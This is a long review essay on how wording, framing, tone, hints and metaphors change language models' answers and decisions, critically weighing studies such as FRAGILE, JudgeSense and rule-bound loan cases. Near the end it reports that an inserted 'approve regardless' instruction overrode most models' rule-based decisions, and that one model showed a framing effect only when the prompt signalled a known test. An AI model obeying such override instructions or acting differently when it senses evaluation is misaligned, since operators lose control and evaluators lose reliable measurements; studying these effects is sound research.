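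This objection gives good reason to doubt any spread of 50 or 70 points from the older studies, but some sensitivity remains. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each set, and for 73% of the questions the mark was the same under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

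Those percentages overstate how often two given wordings disagree, because a question counts even if only one of the 12 templates gives a different result. If exactly one template differed on each of those questions, two templates picked at random would disagree on about 5% of all questions. If the templates split evenly, they would disagree on about 15%. The true figure for these models must lie in that range, which is a more useful baseline than the spread. Average accuracy barely changed because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out.

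The remedy replaces rigid scoring with a language model, but that model's scores can also depend on the wording of the scoring instructions.

### Why repeating the prompt is not enough

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows that a model can give the same answer every time a prompt is repeated but a different answer to a differently worded prompt, so the common practice of testing reliability by repeating a prompt can mislead. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline statistical evidence and asked each for the 20 most likely to be true findings. Over ten runs of one such prompt, each model returned the same list every time. She then compared the lists from two prompts that she describes as differing only in wording. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, Gemini's shared 3 and Claude's shared all 20.

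The two prompts differed in meaning as well as wording. The first told the models to weigh both the size of a gene's effect and the statistical evidence, and the second told them to go primarily by size, so Gemini may simply have followed the new instruction. Claude's perfect overlap isn't reassuring either, because in another of Riasat's ranking tasks it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. The study shows that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, but its evidence on wording is weak.

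Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much cleaner test. They had 25 models grade 880 pieces of text, the way companies now use models to check the output of other models. Each model graded the same text twice under one instruction and once under a reworded one. A typical pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The table shows how often four of the models gave the same verdict when they graded a text again.

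| Model | Rating 1–5, same prompt | Rating 1–5, reworded | True or false, same prompt | True or false, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 84% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 62% | 91% | 89% |

Llama 3 8B never changed a rating when the prompt was repeated, but it changed a third of its ratings when the prompt was reworded. Repeating a prompt detects only sampling randomness, so a model with little randomness can appear reliable even when slightly different text would change its answer.

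Among models that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18 points on ratings of a summary's coherence and 6 points on true-or-false judgments. When models chose the better of two texts, average agreement fell by 3 to 5 points, but those results were too uncertain to show a drop of more than 2 points, the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for a meaningful change. A framing experiment that asks for a rating therefore needs a much larger effect to be convincing than one that asks for a yes or no. The scoring objection is weak here because the models chose from a few fixed labels.

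DeepSeek V4 Flash's result can mislead in the opposite direction. Its agreement on ratings is only 5 points lower with reworded instructions than with repeated ones, a slightly smaller drop than Gemini's, yet DeepSeek is clearly the less reliable of the two. Its ratings are already inconsistent when the instructions are repeated, so rewording can't lower its agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues left such cases out of the average for this reason. The main weakness of their study is that no independent reader checked whether the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, but they published all the templates, so others can check.

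Rewording instructions also affects people, but apparently less than it affects models. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models and ten human graders the same sets of reworded instructions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement. The people scored 0.80. The models scored 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but only 0.24 or 0.40 when it changed (the paper's text and its table give different averages). The similarity in meaning between two instructions, as measured by another language model, did not predict how well the resulting grades agreed. This is consistent with Liu and Chu's finding that prompts with the same meaning can diverge inside a model.

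The 0.89 came from runs with randomness turned almost off. At a more ordinary setting, repeats of the same prompt agreed at only 0.39, about the same as reworded prompts with randomness almost off. In everyday use, a person who rewords a question and gets a new answer often can't tell whether the rewording caused the change. Short of training a model to ignore wording, the obvious remedy is to ask in several wordings and combine the answers. Subasic and colleagues found that doing this selectively gave 86% of the benefit of using all five prompts, at about twice the cost of a single prompt.

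### Politeness, threats and rewards

Advice on prompting often recommends saying please, threatening the model or promising it money. These additions don't change the question, so they belong with changes in format and phrasing, although they do change the social meaning of the request.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per wording. The two wordings did about equally well over the whole set, but their results differed widely on single questions. GPT-4o's success rate was 61 percentage points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another.

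These are the most extreme of 198 questions, and Meincke and colleagues did not correct for selecting them. But with 100 tries per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap above 25 points on any question, so the largest gaps are almost certainly real. They don't show an effect of politeness, though, because general sensitivity to wording explains them equally well. The test found no average effect and compared only one polite wording with one commanding wording. "Kindly answer this question" might have differed from "Please answer" just as much.

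The evidence that rude prompts improve accuracy is weak. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of answers right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The test had 50 questions, so the gap is equivalent to two questions. In a larger study with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) again used 50 questions, averaged ten runs and found a gap of 0.4 points. They also tested seven tones on 570 questions from MMLU, including flattery ("You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed") and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you").

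| Model | No prefix | Polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1, so their effect is not consistent across models. The two models with large losses are the cheapest in the group. Flattery lowered Flash Lite's score more than threats did, which would be surprising if hostility caused the losses. The flattering and threatening prefixes were also the longest, and the study had no neutral prefix of similar length, so an unrelated prefix of that length might have lowered scores as much. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) likewise reports that very rude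 prompts usually did slightly worse than neutral or very polite ones, and that Gemini was comparatively stable.

Promises of money seem to have no effect on models' accuracy on average. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks such as adding numbers, counting zeros and solving small sudokus. Accuracy was 68.6% with a promise of $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% with a statement that there was no bonus. Belotti and colleagues also checked whether gains in some models cancelled losses in others. Nearly all the differences were within two answers out of 20 and in no consistent direction, as chance would produce.

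That is good evidence against a general effect of rewards. It can't rule out the kind of effect Meincke and colleagues saw, because the software generated a new puzzle for each run, so nobody compared the two prompts repeatedly on the same puzzle. Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that a model always works at full effort, since the prompt doesn't alter the underlying procedure. This is doubtful for models that reason before answering, because the prompt can change how much reasoning they write.

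### What is known about newer models

Most of the figures above come from small models or from models that companies have since replaced. The very large spreads come from LLaMA-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. There is less evidence on recent models, but it suggests that their results vary with format and phrasing except on tasks that are easy for them.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared no added prompt, an expert persona and a restricted answer format on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by less than 1 percentage point. All three got about 98% right, so there were few questions where a change in wording was likely to change whether they answered correctly. A small model that had seemed sensitive to the prompt on a first test of 77 questions showed no reliable sensitivity on the larger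 set.

Results differ for open-ended work. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's ideas are when it invents a creature from another planet. Across six wordings of the request, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude scored higher under four wordings and GPT-6 Astra under the other two. Each model gave ten responses per wording, so some of this variation is chance. Some may also be a sensible response to changes in meaning, since one wording includes the word "evolved" and another uses "organism", which covers plants and microbes as well as animals.

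Questions of value also have no answer key, and even labels can change how a model answers them. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a 2025 study by Oh and Demberg in which changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral choices that GPT models made. Researchers had previously reported those choices as the models' ethical preferences.

Such noise can consistently favor one answer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked open models to compare pairs of items, such as which of two rivers is longer, and named each pair in both orders. The smallest Qwen3 model they tested was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position the model favored. Order influenced all ten models, the largest of which had 32 billion weights, though reasoning step by step made them rely more on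 what they knew. A new frame often changes which fact or option comes first, so a fair test of the frame has to present each version in both orders.

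## Experiments that keep the facts and change the frame

Two studies from 2026 tested whether a frame changes a model's decision when the facts stay the same, and their results seem to conflict. Hwang and colleagues rewrote cases to appeal to a different value, which reversed more than a third of the decisions. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins added pleading stories of hardship to cases, which reversed almost none. Both studies tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference.

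### Frames that oppose the model's first choice

FRAGILE, the test set that Hwang and colleagues built, contains 24,070 cases with two options each. They cover moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases, and conflicts between what a person owes to work, family and friends. About two-thirds are conflicts of that last kind. The frames come in three types:

- Value-laden narration rewrites the scenario so that it draws attention to one of ten basic human values, such as security or independence, without naming the value.
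- Temporal framing rewrites the options so that one has effects "right now" and the other "in the long run".
- Vivid narration turns an option into an action scene.

The researchers first had the model decide the plain case ten times and took the majority answer. They then wrote each frame to favor the other option. If the model chose to censor a post, the value-laden version would stress free expression. The temporal version would describe immediate effects of leaving the post up and distant effects of censoring it, and the vivid version would dramatize only the choice to leave it up. The flip rate measures how often a frame overturns a decision it opposes. A user who doesn't know what the model would have decided will sometimes pick a frame that favors that decision, and should expect fewer reversals.

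The table subtracts the paraphrase baseline from each flip rate.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 39.9 − 18.0 = 21.9 | 36.3 − 21.4 = 14.9 | 47.2 − 21.5 = 25.7 |
| Temporal | 30.2 − 23.3 = 6.9 | 23.0 − 15.9 = 7.1 | 37.9 − 19.8 = 18.1 |
| Vivid | 17.4 − 18.5 = −1.1 | 8.6 − 11.3 = −2.7 | 14.0 − 14.0 = 0.0 |

Value-laden narration has a large effect in all three models, but vivid narration flips no more decisions than a paraphrase does. The paper's abstract gives an average flip rate of 28.6%, but that is Llama's figure. The mean of the three models is 27.6%. By a simple average over the nine cells, about 10 percentage points of that are due to the frames, and the rest is noise.

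The temporal effect comes mostly from triage. Temporal framing flipped 79% of Llama's triage decisions, against a baseline of 42%. In the other three domains, Llama's flip rate ranged from 4 points below baseline to 3 points above. Mistral showed the same pattern, and only Qwen responded clearly in every domain. But triage depends on urgency, so a nurse who learns that one patient's treatment will make a difference right now has a good reason to treat that patient first. This frame therefore probably changes the relevant facts.

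Hwang and colleagues describe the effect of vivid narration as weak and close to that of a paraphrase. It may be somewhat stronger, because the decisions it flips tend to involve larger shifts in probability. In Llama, 9.2% of decisions flipped with a substantial shift with vivid narration, against 1.0% with paraphrases. But this evidence is shaky, because another table in the paper gives 3.8% instead of 9.2%.

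### Whether the rewritten cases keep the facts

The value-laden frames have the largest effect and are also the most likely to have changed the facts. Even the milder rewording of the post with harmful ideology, "a post unsafe for people", omits the source of the danger. That would matter to a moderator whose rules ban extremist ideas but allow videos of risky stunts.

A more serious example is among the cases that Hwang and colleagues present as their best. In the original, sacrificing a child "could prevent a future disaster that might extinguish human civilization". The version framed around security makes the disaster certain and the sacrifice the only way to stop it, and omits the cost to the child's family. Someone who weighs consequences should find the sacrifice easier to justify in the second version, whatever they think of the style. In a temporal example, money for a community's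 "immediate needs" becomes money for its "enduring needs", which changes what the money is for. The language model that checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts gave both full marks.

Across the whole set, that checker gave value-laden narration 4.44 out of 5 for keeping the facts, compared with 4.95 for temporal framing and 4.92 for vivid narration. The pass mark was 3, which allowed one or two minor details to change. Human raters also scored value-laden narration lowest. So some of the 15 to 26 points in the table must be a reasonable response to different information. Measuring how much would require a version of FRAGILE with much stricter rewriting.

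### Where the frames act, and what reduces them

Hwang and colleagues looked for the layers at which a frame changes the decision using the logit lens, a method that converts each layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Cases in which the frame flipped the decision looked much like the other cases through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the last few, although value-laden frames began to have a modest effect somewhat earlier.

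The words that gained probability are harder to interpret. Temporal framing raised "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral, which is unsurprising because the frame itself adds "immediately" and "right now" to the prompt. Vivid narration raised "tie" and "tied" in Llama, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as a sign of ambivalence. But their prompt listed "tie" as a permitted answer, so Llama may just have become more likely to give that answer. The value-laden frames raised no recognizable group of words. The method shows roughly where these frames act, but does little to distinguish the inference account from word association.

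Hwang and colleagues also tried to make the decisions more stable. The table gives overall flip rates for three of their attempts.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | General value instruction in the system prompt | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

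Telling the models to be objective seems to have made their flip rates much higher, and so does asking them to reason step by step, which raised Qwen's to 58.3%. These figures probably don't measure framing, because two unrelated sets of decisions between two options disagree about half the time. Under the objectivity instruction, Qwen's flip rate was also nearly the same for value-laden, temporal and vivid frames (52.7%, 52.9% and 53.5%), even though vivid frames had no effect beyond paraphrase without the instruction.

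The most likely explanation is that the researchers compared answers to framed prompts that included the instruction with answers to plain prompts that did not. Hwang and colleagues nearly confirm this when they say that such prompts shift the base responses. A fair test would put the instruction in both prompts. Otherwise, every decision that the instruction changes counts as a framing effect.

The abstract's claim that simple prompts amplify framing also conflicts with an experiment in the appendix. A general instruction to rely on one's values, placed in the system prompt, cut the flip rate by 8 points in Llama, 10 in Qwen and 1 in Mistral. When the instruction came just before or after the case, it had no effect on Llama, slightly raised Mistral's flip rate and lowered Qwen's by less. This result is slightly useful to operators, who can write system prompts, but less useful to users,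 who often can't.

VALIGN, the researchers' own remedy, combines a prompt with activation steering. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it. The software then changes the activations h at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network:

h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

The vector w comes from the model's activations when it is asked what values it uses to make decisions, and α sets how strongly it is added. The four vectors vᵢ are the directions in which temporal and vivid frames moved the activations most. Subtracting h*'s component along each of them removes whatever the model has encoded there, including anything useful.

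VALIGN had the lowest flip rate in every model, but for Qwen it beat the value instruction alone by only 1 point. It also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Stable decisions can still be wrong, and on role conflicts VALIGN lowered accuracy for two of the models. Llama's fell by 5 to 14 points, depending on the frame, and Mistral's fell by 19 points under value-laden narration, while Qwen's rose by up to 17 points.

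### A hardship story and a credit score

Chun and Elkins studied decisions that follow written rules. They wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, and made 18 versions of each, for a total of 162 prompts. Eight models, ranging from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each prompt 20 times.

In one case, a homeowner wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a credit score of at least 680, and hers is 672, so the correct decision is to deny. One version adds a vivid story about losing her housing and being in danger. Another adds a passage about a botanical garden, within 10% of the story's length. Neither passage changes her score, so the model should deny both times. A third version raises her score to 700, so the model should approve. This version is important because a model that denied everyone would pass the first two.

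Across all nine cases, the emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Decisions differed in only 2.9% of matched pairs, slightly more often against the applicant than in her favor. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. When the facts changed, the models made the correct decision 82% of the time. Most of the errors came from two grade appeals in which the rules about documents were open to interpretation.

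To compare this result with people, Chun and Elkins use Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions on a scale that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The best-known experiment on gain and loss framing is an example of a large h. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. Tversky and Kahneman described the same programs to other participants in terms of deaths, so that 400 would die for certain under one and there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die under the other. Only 22% of this group chose the certain one. The difference between 72% and 22% gives an h of about 1.

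The models' h was 0.003. If a bank approves 35% of applications, an h of 0.003 would change the approval rate by about 0.14 percentage points. The range that Chun and Elkins cite for people, 0.3 to 0.8, would raise the rate to between 50% and 74%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. No person decided these nine cases, and Chun and Elkins call a direct human test the most important next step. Their closest human parallel is a review of 48 studies of jurors who were told to disregard inadmissible evidence. But a confession can inform a juror about the defendant's guilt even if the judge rules it out, whereas a hardship story has no bearing on whether 672 is below 680. Neither FRAGILE nor this study gave models the same case framed as gains and as losses, so the disease problem is a point of comparison here, not a result about models.

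### Attempts to break the result

The obvious objection is that the prompts told the models to ignore the stories, so Chun and Elkins removed those instructions and made several other changes.

| Version of the test | Change in approvals caused by the story, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
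| Story placed among the case facts, rules against such stories deleted | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answers in ordinary prose instead of a fixed format | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be as persuasive as possible | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Borderline cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

They treat any effect within 3 points of zero as negligible. Every estimate in the table is that small, but only the first interval lies entirely within that range. For the hardest version, with the story among the facts and no rule against using it, the interval includes an effect of almost 6 points. The true effect is probably smaller, because these intervals pool cases that models nearly always approve with cases they nearly always deny, which makes the results look more variable than they are. The number of models tested without the instruction is also unclear, since the main text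 counts all eight and an appendix counts three.

Two further tests help to explain the result. Models could have memorized common thresholds such as 680, so Chun and Elkins used unusual ones such as 723 instead. Three models then made every decision correctly, with or without a story. Chun and Elkins also read the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering. In that text, the model mentioned the emotional story in every case that had one, then explicitly set it aside before applying the rules.

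The models' decisions could still be changed. When Chun and Elkins added an instruction at the top of the prompt to approve regardless, approvals rose from 34% to 85%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the instruction, but the other seven models largely did. For a user trying to control one of those seven, a blunt instruction was far more effective than even the most moving story.

Chun and Elkins limit their conclusion to single English prompts in which clear rules decide the case. The story always followed the facts in their main experiment, and nobody rated how moving the stories were. They also warn that indifference to hardship could be a fault in decisions that call for compassion, such as disability accommodations or asylum claims.

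### What separates the two results

The most important difference is probably how open the cases were. In FRAGILE, a neutral paraphrase flipped between 11% and 23% of decisions, depending on the model and which framing it was the baseline for. In the rule-bound cases, replacing a plea for mercy with an unrelated passage flipped 2.9% of decisions. Many of FRAGILE's cases were therefore close calls even without framing, while most of the rule-bound cases were not. Under the inference account, frames should matter little in the mortgage case, because a score of 672 leads to a denial however the model interprets the rest of the file.

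The borderline cases that Chun and Elkins added give some support to this explanation. In one, a student had finished 40% of an assignment, and the model had to decide whether that was "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points on average, by 50 in Llama 3 8B and by 37 in Grok 4.1 Fast. The interval for the average runs from −1.5 to +17.9, and this was the largest effect among many comparisons, so it needs a fresh test. In a second case, the applicant's credit score was exactly 680. All the models approved it every time, which suggests that it wasn't borderline. A third, about a patient with intermittent confusion, divided the models' answers but showed no effect of the story, so an open question isn't sufficient for a frame to work, though it may be necessary.

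The kind of frame matters too. Vivid narration, the frame in FRAGILE most like an emotional story, also had no effect beyond that of paraphrase, even on open questions, so the two studies roughly agree about drama. Value-laden narration rewrites the description of the case, while the hardship story leaves the description intact and adds a passage next to it. Neither study separated the effect of the frame from the effect of the task. A researcher could do so by putting value-laden descriptions into the mortgage file and hardship stories into the moral dilemmas.

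The direction of the frame explains less than one might expect. FRAGILE's frames always oppose the model's first choice, whereas hardship stories always favor the applicant. In three of the nine rule-bound cases, the applicant already deserved a favorable decision, so a story could hardly help. In the other six, a story could have overturned a correct refusal, but the average effect was still slightly below zero.

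Model size is also a weak explanation. Mistral 7B had one of the smaller responses in FRAGILE, yet value-laden frames still flipped its decisions 15 points more often than paraphrases did. In the rule-bound cases, the stories made it 2.6 points less generous, and missing answers may explain even that difference. Hwang and colleagues found value-laden flip rates of 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but without a paraphrase baseline. They also report 86% for Llama 3.1 70B across all three framings. That figure is best ignored because it also lacks a baseline and comes from a table in which percentages that should total 100 total more than 135.

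If framing has more effect on open questions, its effect on the loan file from earlier should depend on the bank's instructions. When a bank tells the model to decline anyone with more than three late payments in 24 months, "on time with 22 of 24" should get the same answer as "late with 2 of 24". When a bank asks the model for its overall judgment, the choice of words could decide the loan.

### Movement in the intended direction

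Another weakness of FRAGILE's design is that the frame always favors the option the model didn't choose. Each case has only two options, so every flip counts as a success for the frame, even if the model flipped only because the text changed. Subtracting the paraphrase baseline helps, but value-laden narration changes more of the text than a paraphrase does, so it could cause more of these flips. Testing frames that favor the model's first choice would separate this effect from persuasion. If those frames produced just as many flips, the cause would be the change in the text rather than persuasion.

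Kim, Choi and colleagues measured direction explicitly. They gave three small models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or was left undecided. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others stressed one of the three answers. Their measure for each answer is:

shift = P(answer | prompt that stresses it) − P(answer | neutral prompt)

If a prompt only disturbs the model, this number should be as likely to fall as to rise.

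| Model | Pairs that got different answers under different prompts | Shift toward "follows" | Shift toward "contradicts" | Shift toward "undecided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 57% | +24 points | +13 | +27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24% | 0 | +8 | +16 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | −5 | +10 | +24 |

Seven of the nine shifts go clearly in the intended direction. The two exceptions are both for "follows", where Qwen didn't shift and Mistral shifted in the opposite direction.

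A prompt can shift a model's answers in the intended direction and still make it less accurate on other sentence pairs. The prompt that stressed contradiction raised the share of real contradictions Qwen identified from 81% to 97%, but lowered the share of pairs it correctly identified as ones where the second sentence followed from the first from 87% to 78%. Its overall accuracy barely changed. With the prompt that stressed uncertainty, Mistral identified only 1% of contradictions, down from 19%.

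In a second experiment, the models checked claims against a set of evidence. When prompted to look for evidence against the claim, Mistral caught 30% of the false claims instead of 11%. However, it accepted only 38% of the true ones, down from 71%, and cited irrelevant evidence more often. The bank employee who writes "look first for signs that she will not repay" might similarly end up refusing more bad loans, but also many more good ones.

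In the third experiment, Kim, Choi and colleagues gave the models questions that require combining several facts. They told the models to treat a question as, for instance, a comparison or a chain in which one fact leads to the next. They scored each reply by multiplying the quality of the answer by the quality of the supporting facts. Matching the instruction to the type of question slightly lowered the average score in all three models. A prompt seems to push a model toward an answer more easily than it changes how the model solves a problem.

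These prompts are closer to instructions than to the frames in FRAGILE, because they openly tell the model what to look for. Each prompt also had only one wording, and Kim, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they would need several paraphrases to separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of its phrasing. Since all three models received the same prompts, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

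### Questions that suggest an answer

Users often frame a question without meaning to, by putting their own guess into it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one, a person wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the court papers. Legal experts classified this as a question about courts. A user might ask "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?" about the same facts.

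The researchers also added premises that supported a right or wrong answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the store. A premise can add new information, so the cleanest test is a question that only names an option. The table shows how often nine open models chose the right category from a list in that test.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Gap |
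|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 points |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 41% | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% | 36 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 15 |

These effects are much larger than most in FRAGILE, and they shrink as models get larger in every model family. Larger models also benefit less from a correct hint. Llama 70B was less accurate than Llama 8B when the question named the right answer, but far more accurate when the question named a wrong one. The 70B model mostly gave the same answer whatever the user suggested, which is better for someone who wants an independent opinion.

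When the question itself stayed neutral, accuracy was higher with the misleading premises (67% to 85%) than with no premise (55% to 62%). The premises may have repeated useful details from the case, or the scoring may differ between the two conditions. Either way, this part of the test doesn't show that misleading premises reduce accuracy.

Kim, Bean and colleagues put more emphasis on a stricter score, which counts a case only if the model answers every version of it correctly. All nine models scored zero on yes-or-no questions. Each case had about 63 such questions, so even a model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all of them right in only 4% of cases. Half of the basic wordings were also negative, as in "This is not a courts question, correct?", and even people disagree about what "no" means in reply. Average accuracy on these questions was 52%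 to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Trouble with negation probably contributed as much to the zeros as framing did.

Hints had less effect on actions. In a simulated home, GPT-4.1 mini directed a robot through household tasks and completed 58% of the work when the instruction hinted at the correct plan, 53% when it hinted at a wrong one, and 56% when it was neutral. The hints made almost no difference on tasks with no constraints on place or order. When the task specified where things had to go, a misleading hint lowered completion from 66% to 59%.

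## Experiments with metaphors and stories

A metaphor can change how a reader sees a case without adding facts, so it should test framing more cleanly than most of FRAGILE's rewritten cases. The best-known experiment of this kind was on people, and later studies suggest its effect is smaller and less certain than it first seemed.

### Crime in Addison

In the first experiment of *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 485 students read a report on crime in the city of Addison and write down what the city should do. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. Both gave the same statistics, and each repeated its metaphor in a later sentence. Proposals for more police or harsher penalties counted as enforcement, and proposals for better schools, jobs or healthcare counted as reform. Of the students who read the beast version, 74% proposed enforcement, compared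 with 56% of those who read the virus version. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most, while most named the statistics.

Four online experiments then cut the metaphor down to a single word and varied where it appeared.

| What people read | What they did | Chose enforcement, "beast" | Chose enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor in several phrases | Proposed a solution | 74% | 56% |
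| One metaphorical word in the first sentence | Proposed a solution | 71% | 54% |
| No metaphor, after giving a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | Proposed a solution | 64% | 65% |
| One metaphorical word in the first sentence | Picked an issue to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| One metaphorical word in the last sentence | Picked an issue to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The synonym task is the human equivalent of mentioning a stomach virus in the Addison report. It made people think of the word without applying it to crime. Their proposals didn't differ, so word association alone doesn't seem to explain the metaphor's effect on people.

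The metaphor also had no effect when it appeared in the last sentence, even though readers made their choice right after seeing it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what follows, such as the statement that the city's "defense systems have weakened". Language models might show the same pattern for a different reason. In most of them, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a metaphor at the start can change how the model processes the rest of the report, while one at the end can affect only what comes after it, including the answer.

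### A failed replication and a reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, replaced the open question with a list of policies and again found that the metaphor had an effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed up that version in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no effect. They added a neutral report that began by calling crime a "problem", and versions without the later phrases that could support either metaphor. Each person ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. In the largest of the four experiments, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

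Two of the experiments also asked people for their preferences before they read anything. Every version of the report, including the neutral one, moved people toward enforcement, so reading about rising crime apparently had this effect whatever the metaphor. The three smaller experiments had only about a 27% chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one.

*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) replied that the results were skewed because Steen and colleagues had counted one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs, as enforcement. People had rated these programs at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programs as reform and combined data from the fourth experiment with their own new data. In the combined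 data, enforcement was the first choice of 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers.

The new classification is defensible because it uses ratings from the same period as the data. But under the old one, the effect in the combined data was reversed, and "virus" readers favored enforcement more. The effect is not robust, because its direction depends on how one policy is classified.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment without the disputed policy. Given a choice between police patrols and education, 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers chose patrols. The reported p-value of 0.039 is for a test of whether more than half of all 521 choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, so a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the metaphor had no effect. Across all these studies, the metaphor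 probably shifts people's choices by a few percentage points. The original 18-point gap is therefore too high a human baseline for comparisons with models.

### Few repeats on language models

Few studies have directly repeated the Addison experiment on language models. In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes examined more broadly whether models show the framing effects that psychologists find in people. No one seems to have run a large version of the Addison experiment with neutral paraphrases as a baseline.

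A language model has probably read about the experiment being repeated, which is rarely true of human participants, and this could affect the result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the kind of choice that Tversky and Kahneman gave people, between a sure option and a gamble. The model nearly always took the sure option, whether the outcomes were framed as gains or losses, so the framing had almost no effect. A framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and it was larger in an unfamiliar scenario than in the famous one.

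The model may have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and reproduced it, or it may have responded to the sign that someone was testing it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it had only one scenario of each kind. Either way, a model that recommended prison when crime was described as a beast and schools when it was described as a virus might only be repeating a published finding. A convincing test would need a new city and new metaphors.

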